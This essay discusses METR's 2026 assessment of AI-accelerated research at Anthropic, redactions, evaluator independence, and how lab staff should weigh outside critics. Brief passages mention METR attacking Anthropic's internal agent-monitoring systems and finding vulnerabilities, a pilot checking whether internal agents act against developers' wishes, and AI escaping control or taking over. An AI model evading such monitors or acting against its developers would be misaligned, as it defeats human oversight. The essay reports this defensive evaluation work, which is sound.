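The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions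 fitted the data about equally well.

METR also repeated the analysis with other developers' models included, and the figure fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

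Internal data mattered most for judging whether the change would last, which outsiders could not have worked out from launches alone. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. With those models included, a lasting change in the trend looked more likely than a single jump.

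METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people now tried far more of the experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

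### Employees' own estimates of the speed-up

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate when colleagues polled them informally on Slack in October about their own work. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, which everyone in the channel can see, so later voters may have followed earlier ones. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

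The gap between 12 and 2 does not show that employees exaggerate sixfold, because an engineer may write code 12 times as fast and still wait as long as before for a training run to finish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the two figures may be consistent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2.

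Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, using a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

rate of discovery = constant × labour^½ × experimental compute^½

If experimental compute doesn't grow any faster, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for methods to advance 2 to 3 times faster, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to perhaps 10 times, close to what the staff reported, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and need more labour to keep up the same pace.

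The agreement depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take slightly less than 5 times the labour, and if it were 0.3, it would take almost 40 times. Nobody knows the exponent precisely enough for Cotra's calculation to confirm a poll, but the calculation does show that a large personal speed-up and a much smaller one for the whole company can both be real.

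An earlier disagreement concerned a claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests making such claims precise by asking whether the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical employees doing four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it was very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An employee who says "four times" may be thinking only of the tasks that AI helps with most.

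Outsiders, by contrast, underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People inside the labs had been warning for months that progress was quickening. Their estimates of their own productivity were a poor guide to how much faster the company was moving, but outsiders who ignored their warnings for that reason missed a real change.

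### Anthropic's August report and the private version

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said publicly on the same subject a few months earlier, in an August report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed.

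METR could also read a private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's early indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

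The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out the chance that the guess was too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company estimated the figure at about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It would then see about a 25% chance that the true figure exceeded two. Someone who read only that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research would probably have put the chance much lower.

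Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the difference. A higher figure would have brought Anthropic closer to a threshold in its safety policy and might have alarmed regulators, but it might also have impressed the investors Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to. Companies often simplify uncertain estimates for public summaries, and someone with no stake in the outcome might have chosen the same words.

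METR had already found a similar problem in May 2026, when it reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). METR thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

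The May review also said that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job by itself. This criticism became more important in July, when a version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect that includes a threshold for such a speedup.

In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the current level of danger but thought the company had presented the evidence badly. The miscounted answer and the August wording both made the situation look more reassuring than it was. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that sincere employees can reach a defensible conclusion and still describe it too favourably.

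### The disagreement about the early-warning threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before its models become dangerous.

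According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for the threshold. The company must see, or expect to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met both conditions.

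Someone could accept METR's estimate and still doubt this, because METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest rate was 20% above the average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate.

METR's estimate of AI's share creates another complication. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate because of hiring and other changes, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's public statement in August, which compared its research with the same research done without AI, could therefore have been correct even if its models were improving at twice the earlier pace. The company could have helped readers by making clear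 which comparison it was using.

In the week METR published its review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had done so. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so it could accept the result that METR's review pointed towards without deciding whether the July models had already reached the threshold.

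METR's report may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already signalled that it was close. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose anything that investors might later accuse it of hiding. This makes Anthropic's statement in the filing more credible than the same words in a blog post, though lawyers may prefer to disclose a risk too early rather than too late.

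The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, but the public got no outside opinion until METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after that date. If the pace of progress had really doubled, Anthropic's models improved as much in those sixteen weeks as they once did in thirty-two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't, and recommends that it do so next time.

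### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about what Anthropic removed. The company could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

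According to METR, Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that protecting them made METR's work harder to check, but said they were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. In October, Anthropic had also said that one reason to let evaluators see what the public can't is that malicious people could use some safety information.

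These reasons are plausible. An account of exactly how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help its competitors, and people who worry about the race should be glad if competitors don't get it. But a company that cared only about profit would withhold the same material, so the redactions are no evidence of which motive was stronger. They also reveal little about the missing evidence, because Anthropic would want to hide a useful trade secret whether it made the acceleration look larger or smaller than METR's public figures do.

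METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This arrangement still lets a lab keep evidence secret, but it is much better than one in which outsiders don't know that any evidence is missing.

Redactions mattered less in an earlier project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. An evaluator can probably discuss that without revealing how a lab trains its models, whereas evidence about why research has sped up consists largely of details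 about training. So even if a lab promises to redact only a narrow class of information, that class may include most of the evidence an evaluator needs on a particular subject.

As a result, readers of the November assessment can check some of its claims much better than others. They can examine the public test scores and dispute the statistical choices that move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. But they can't see the reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI, or the analysis behind what may be METR's most alarming conclusion, that no clear bottleneck would stop research from speeding up further. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

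Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were asking outside groups to verify and audit labs' safety before anyone had worked out what the groups should check. Bank examiners can compare a bank's books with established rules, but AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, and other researchers can't improve on a judgement without seeing its basis. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

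A second organisation could partly remedy this by reading the unredacted evidence and reporting whether it reached the same conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Either step would let more people check METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors, though the secrets would be harder to protect if more people knew them.

### How independent METR is

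A month before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not meaningfully check the company because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest.

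Friendship could make evaluators too generous, and METR and Anthropic may share mistaken assumptions about AI. Adding an evaluator from a different background would help more than adding another friend of METR's.

The small staff limits what METR can notice. Two and a half people can study one subject closely for eleven weeks, but they can't follow what 5,300 employees are doing. An embedded evaluator is most useful for answering a specific question, and is much less likely than ordinary employees to come across a problem nobody thought to ask about.

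Anthropic can also influence which questions METR asks. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The dispute over OpenAI's promise to give Superalignment 20% of its compute shows how useful such a figure would be. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The reason may have been innocent, such as a shortage of time, but a bank could not cancel part of its examination in this way.

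METR acknowledges that criticising a lab's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An invented example shows how this should change the way people read its reports. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem, and that an evaluator with full access always finds it. An evaluator who is not afraid of losing access reports the problem 90% of the time, and fails to only through honest misjudgement. A reassuring report from this evaluator lowers the chance of a hidden problem to about 2%. An evaluator who is afraid of losing access reports the problem only 60% of the time, so a reassuring report lowers the chance only to about 9%.

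Fear of losing access therefore weakens METR's reassurance about the July models more than it weakens its criticism. If METR felt pressure to please Anthropic, it still published its complaint about the redactions and its doubts about the August report. It has also reported flaws at both companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, which says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Gyges said the plan to embed METR looked like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's later criticism of Anthropic makes that harder to believe, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

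METR also has reasons to find alarming things, so an alarming finding didn't necessarily take courage to report. It raised its $71 million partly to track whether AI is starting to improve itself, and people will value that work more if it is. Anthropic, too, may have welcomed the estimate that it was moving twice as fast, which came two weeks before it sold shares to the public.

People also move between labs and evaluators. One member of the November team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These are sensible precautions, but on such a small team one person's conflict affects a large share of the work. Evaluators who hope to join a lab have a reason not to make enemies there, even if they have no offer.

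Hiring former lab employees as evaluators brings different problems. Someone like Benton knows where a lab keeps its evidence and which official explanations to doubt, which an outsider might take months to learn. But former employees may also own shares in the lab, hold a grievance against it, or have friends there whose work they would have to criticise. If METR hired only people who had never worked at a lab, it would avoid most of these conflicts but lose much of the expertise that makes its assessments useful.

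### Why this doesn't measure net impact

METR's work at Anthropic covers how fast the company's research is moving and how dangerous its models are. It doesn't measure the company's net impact, and wasn't meant to. Evidence that Anthropic has doubled its pace will suggest harm to someone who thinks faster progress leaves too little time for safety research, but someone who accepts the race argument may be relieved that a careful lab is pulling ahead. METR's report doesn't show how fast OpenAI, Google or Chinese developers would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

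Embedded evaluators could still help assess one part of the race argument, the claim that a lab is more careful than whoever would replace it. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could ask both the same questions, such as how often a failed safety test delayed a launch, and publish the answers side by side. For now, though, either lab could redact its own answers.

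## Whether staff should defer to outside assessments

People who work at the labs also read METR's reports and their former colleagues' open letters. An employee who believes her lab does good, but finds that well-informed outsiders believe it does harm, has to decide how far to move towards their view. Philosophers have debated the general question for about twenty years, mostly with much simpler examples.

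### Disagreement between equals

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagined friends splitting a restaurant bill. They agree on the total and the tip, and one of them works out in her head that each person owes $43. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thought that each should then consider the other's answer about as likely as their own. Philosophers call the two diners epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. The equal-weight view is that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own.

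Adam Elga put the idea more generally in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also in 2007. Before working through a question, a person can estimate how likely she would be to be right if she and a certain adviser disagreed. Elga thought her confidence after a real disagreement should equal that estimate. If she would have expected to be right in 80% of such disputes, she can stay 80% confident. With a peer, she would have expected to be right in 50%, so she has to give the two answers equal weight. Elga also argued against favouring oneself. Someone who sides with herself whenever she and an equally reliable friend disagree will gradually collect what looks like evidence that she is the better judge, although nobody has checked any of the answers.

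Thomas Kelly replied in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this neglects the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who made no mistake ends up with a worse answer. Kelly thought she could reasonably move less, because the original evidence still counts alongside the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who has better evidence than her critic has a simpler reason to move less, because the critic isn't her peer. Elga would agree that she needn't move halfway to his view.

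The difficulty with following Kelly's advice is that both people usually think they are the one who read the evidence correctly.

### More evidence and more bias

A lab employee and an outside critic are not equally placed to judge the lab's impact, but it is hard to know which of them is the better judge. The employee has seen evidence that the critic hasn't, but her shares, friendships and career depend on how she interprets it.

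Suppose a staff member's inside knowledge alone would make her right in 75 of 100 disagreements with informed outsiders. If motivated reasoning makes her get a third of those 75 wrong, she is right in only 50 and should give the outsiders' judgment the same weight as her own. If it makes her get more than a third wrong, she should trust their judgment more than hers. She can make a fair guess at how much her inside knowledge helps, because she knows which meetings she attended and which test results she read. But how often motivated reasoning misleads her is something she can't observe, because it feels like ordinary reasoning to her.

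Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) discusses a similar problem. A junior doctor makes a diagnosis, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor may feel fine and may even be right, but should still become less confident, because tired people make mistakes they don't notice. Rechecking the reasoning while still tired helps only a little. Unlike the doctor, who can sleep and look again in the morning, an employee can't temporarily set aside the friendships and shares that might bias her.

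Elga's answer to messy political disputes could also mislead a lab employee. He pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side has much reason to regard the other as peers. Lab employees and the lab's critics often disagree about how hard alignment is, whether Chinese developers would stop, and how honest the lab's leaders are. An employee who judged critics by their answers to those questions would find most of them unreliable and never have to change her mind. But if her stake in the lab has influenced all her own answers, their consistency is poor evidence that any of them is right.

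### Bengio's appeal to lab staff

Yoshua Bengio argued for listening to outsiders largely by describing his own failure to do so. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which the AI news site Transformer published on 8 October, he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that their field was building something unsafe. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time.

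Bengio could not keep this up after ChatGPT's release. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened much earlier to the people who warned them. He had understood the technology better than nearly anyone, and he blames his mistake on love of the work, not money. An employee who gave away all her shares could still make the same mistake because she loves the work.

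Bengio asks staff to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. His own history suggests that reflection may not be enough, and it is a stronger argument for deference than the one he makes. He had years to reflect, but an event he hadn't expected changed his mind. Others had disagreed with him all along, so he might have done better to give their opinion some weight even while he found their arguments unconvincing.

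He doesn't condemn those who stay, and grants that they have real reasons to, including access to "vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he thinks the labs' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. At the UN Security Council, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very like his own, yet he thinks they don't act like people who believe they have a choice. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He concludes that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave.

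His concession about information is compatible with most of this, because most of his reasons concern the race between companies and countries, which employees don't see much better than he does. But a member of a safety team can check whether her own lab has given safety research a lower priority, as he claims the companies have. If she finds that it hasn't, she can discount that claim without dismissing what he wrote about China.

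A single confession also can't show how often staff should listen to warnings, because scientists who ignored a warning that turned out to be wrong have little reason to write an open letter about it. And the catastrophe Bengio fears hasn't happened, so the people who warned him have not been proved right about everything.

Lab staff do not appear to have answered Bengio in public the way Evan Hubinger and others answered Jacob Coxon. Two of the most detailed defences of working at a lab came a year earlier, from people who had recently decided to join Anthropic.

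### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He wanted to help design Claude's character, and also to see up close a process he had written about from a distance for years. He had just spent much of a year working out what he considered the most promising plan for aligning superintelligence, and the work had made him more pessimistic. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan. Hubinger admitted much the same ten months later.

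Carlsmith anticipated the problem Bengio describes. He worried that the company might be an echo chamber, and that people absorb the opinions of those around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who held different views on AI and to manage his finances so that he could leave. But he would not promise in advance to reject anything that brought him closer to his colleagues' views. He didn't think he had strong enough reason "to mistrust my future conclusions".

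That would have been an odd promise, since he was joining partly to learn. But if he comes to agree with his colleagues, he will find it hard to tell whether he has learned something or just adapted to them. Asking what his job could have taught him would help. If he thought better of Anthropic's safety testing after watching it for a year, that would be a reasonable response to evidence. If a year of designing Claude's character made him more certain that China would never agree to slow down, he should be suspicious, because little in that work could have taught him that.

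He had also heard that Anthropic suffered from groupthink and was overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of profit. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to see for himself. That is sensible, but by the time he could judge the culture, he would also be part of it.

Carlsmith granted several other objections. Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who work on AI safety, so a shared mistake there could do a lot of damage, and he accepted that he was adding to this risk. He was wary of any argument for the company that relied on it doing good even when that would cripple its business. He thought Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race even if no other lab did, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

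One reader said the essay read like a complete justification for refusing the job, and accused Carlsmith of using convoluted reasoning to accept it. Another thought he simply weighed the objections differently. We can't tell from the essay which reader was right, because a careful person who is rationalising will also list the objections and explain why they don't quite succeed.

### Karnofsky's argument about the race

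Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife is the company's president and one of its co-founders, so he has a large financial stake in it, and he says nobody could have regarded him as independent wherever he worked. But in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he made an argument that people can assess without trusting him.

Critics often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but fears that the others won't. Karnofsky agreed that, if so, each company that raced would be part of the problem. But he thought too many developers didn't want to slow down, because they didn't believe in the risks or didn't mind them. They would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who wanted to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expected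 progress to slow only slightly. He would welcome the delay but thought the loss of careful people would outweigh it. He nonetheless rated humanity's handling of the technology at close to 0 out of 10.

Karnofsky also drew on his experience funding animal welfare campaigns. Advocates had persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, which he thought had been much easier than changing the law. Perhaps half or more of the promises had held. He hoped a frontier lab could similarly develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. But the pressure on food companies came from protesters, not a rival egg producer, so his example supports campaigning from outside at least as well as joining a company. He thought outside groups could have as much impact.

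In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that many lab leaders shared his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. He thought competition affected both what they built and how they saw themselves. Whether the companies are right depends largely on Karnofsky's claim about their rivals. Some evidence on that claim has since appeared.

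In the summer of 2026, lab employees began signing a statement that, according to Jack Clark of Anthropic, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list of signatories, shows 1,134 on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. So many people at Anthropic's rivals, including some of the most senior, want the ability to slow down together. This makes the situation look more like a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought. It doesn't refute him, though, because signing is easy and a request for tools is not a promise to use them. The list also shows little about what Chinese developers want. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some staff don't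 feel free to say even this under their own names.

Karnofsky planned to rely on other people for some of these questions. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay, he considered what he would do about an AI that might be able to take over the world and might want to. His decision on whether to pause would depend on what a pause could achieve, and he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other companies. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a lab's own policy team shares most of the lab's biases.

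### Which outsiders to believe

Critics of the labs have disagreed sharply about whether staff should quit. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for a position he opposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition of SURA as the view that employees who worry about alignment should leave, whether they work on capabilities or on safety, and whether or not they think their company is better than its competitors. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback in which the companies most concerned about alignment build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer.

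Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He agreed that a pause will probably not happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome rests on the fallback, and he called this Alexander's best point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was harsher. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he thought the fallback amounted to the same thing as an openly nationalistic plan to dominate the world through AI, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to be ahead of the bad ones.

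Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposed that one lab stop its capabilities research, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if no other lab followed. A worried employee might stay at a lab that did this.

A staff member who resolved to follow outside opinion would therefore hear advice to quit, to stay, and to press her employer to pause. She couldn't average this advice the way she could average probabilities. Counting critics wouldn't help much either, because they had all read one another. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, found Alexander's position deeply distasteful but didn't want to win "because of the volume of missives".

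Outsiders can have a stake too. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In his letter to lab staff, he announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work, and said that it and similar organisations lacked time "and people like you". He was therefore recruiting the same people he was advising to quit. This gives him a reason to overrate how much good a lab researcher could do elsewhere, although he has no shareholders to please and may well have founded LawZero because he already believed what he now tells others. His account of his past mistakes deserves more trust, because it does not make him look good.

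Both sides of the wider public debate have funding. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to draw attention to AI risk, and argued that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the attacks on those groups. An employee who follows the debate on social media may be hearing from both campaigns.

Many outsiders also lack basic facts about the labs. Several well-informed ones underestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving until METR examined the company's internal data. An employee would do better to choose different people for different questions, such as a specialist in Chinese AI companies or a former employee of a rival. She should choose them before she learns what they think of her lab, or she may pick advisers who agree with her.

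Employees who ignore all these people may still be deferring to their own leaders. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's staff to "stop deferring to Dario on politics" and to ask whether the company's actions made sense for the goals they believed it had. He claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists were much less frank about extinction with officials than the company was in public. Samin is a determined critic, but he suggested that staff ask the officials themselves, so they could check this claim without taking his word for it.

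### Three rules applied to one employee

An employee could defer to outsiders completely, average her view with theirs, or follow a split rule, relying mainly on herself for internal questions and mainly on them for external ones. An example with invented numbers shows how the three approaches differ.

Suppose a staff member tests models for dangerous abilities. She scores her lab's net impact by adding an internal score for how carefully it works to an external score for its effects on the world, with zero as neutral. She gives it +3 and +2, for a total of +5. One critic thinks the lab is careless and gives it −4 and −1. Another accepts that it is fairly careful but thinks it has made the race much worse, and gives it +1 and −6. Both critics' totals are −5. Under the split rule, she weights her own view at 80% on the internal score and 20% on the external score.

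| Rule | Against the critic of the lab's safety practice | Against the critic of its effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Her own view | +5 | +5 |
| Full deference | −5 | −5 |
| Averaging | 0 | 0 |
| Split rule | +1.2 | −1.8 |

Against the critic of the lab's safety practice, the internal part is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) = 1.6 and the external part is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. Against the critic of the lab's effect on the race, the internal part is 2.6 and the external part is −4.4.

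Full deference would make sense for an employee who was badly biased and knew little, but it would require a better-informed employee to disregard things she has seen. If a critic believes that her lab never delays a launch over a failed test, and she ran the test that delayed the last launch, she has no reason to defer to the critic on that point.

Averaging protects her against a bias whose size she can't estimate, and it follows from the equal-weight view if she and the critic are equally reliable overall. But it gives every critic the same weight, whether the dispute is about her own test results or Chinese policy.

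The split rule makes better use of what each person knows, and here the verdict depends on what the two people disagree about. It also shows the limits of her inside knowledge. When she disagrees with the critic of the lab's effect on the race, the total would be −1.4 even if she fully trusted her own judgement of the internal part. Many employees may be in this position. When Coxon criticised Anthropic, for instance, proof that its safety practice was sound would have addressed little of his criticism.

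The rule's main weakness is that a biased person can decide which questions are internal. "We are more careful than our rivals" sounds like an internal claim, but half of it is about the rivals. "Our leaders would stop if they had to" is a forecast, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record. She should give her own view a high weight only for things she has seen, and a much lower weight for her opinion of her bosses' character, which her friendships and shares are most likely to affect. If her weight on the internal part fell below about 63%, the verdict against the critic of the lab's safety practice would turn negative too.

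She may also know facts relevant to the external part, such as that her lab held back a model when a competitor was about to release one. Outsiders who learned this might revise the external score, so she should share such facts where she can rather than just wait for their verdict.

However she forms her own view, she should report what she has seen without mixing in other people's opinions. If she moved her view halfway towards the critics' before speaking, listeners would mistake her statement for independent testimony from inside the lab, when half of it repeated the critics' view.

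### The lab's impact and the effect of one job

Suppose she settles on −1.8 and concludes that her lab does harm. She still doesn't know whether to leave, because her own job may do good even at a harmful lab. Carlsmith thought some people he knew were right to work at institutions he considered more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

Carlsmith set out the opposing argument that someone who joins an institution should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. A person who works for a harmful institution should therefore expect to do harm. The details of a particular job can outweigh this presumption, but he thought people should examine each case and allow for their own biases. Even if the consequences are good, taking part might be morally wrong, though Carlsmith's intuition was that it is acceptable for at least some safety researchers.

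An engineer who speeds up training at the same lab can't use that defence if the harm comes from speed, and might be doing harm even if the lab's score were +1.2. The overall assessment of the lab matters most to staff such as fundraisers, whose work supports everything the company does.

Her own job, testing models for dangerous abilities, looks like one of the better ones. But safety staff also lend the lab credibility, because investors, regulators and job applicants may trust a company more when thoughtful people who worry about extinction work there. Samin argues that Anthropic recruits from the communities most concerned about AI risk by making public statements that appeal to them, much as OpenAI once attracted talent by being a nonprofit.

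This can make her net impact negative even if her work stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her tests do 10 units more good than her replacement's would. Suppose also that her presence has a 20% chance of persuading a talented engineer to join who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, and that this engineer's work would do 30 units of harm. The expected harm is 6 units, which leaves a net good of 4. If the chance is 40%, the expected harm is 12 units, for a net harm of 2. She can judge her tests fairly well, but she may never learn whether her presence influenced someone's decision to join.

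Staying can also give a critic influence. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that an employee who owns shares may more easily persuade colleagues to accept a costly safety measure, because she would lose money too. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence also attracted attention because he still worked there. But a resignation can also draw attention to a danger, as Coxon's did, and Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. It may work less well after many others have done it.

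Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic would suggest some endorsement of it, and thought this partly accurate, because he felt better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors'. He published his reservations so that people could see how much endorsement he meant. Few employees have his readership, and most outsiders will notice only that a lab has a large safety team. An employee who stays can still state publicly which of her lab's decisions she supports and which she doesn't. If the lab won't let her, she can't correct the impression her presence gives, and that counts against staying however good her tests are.
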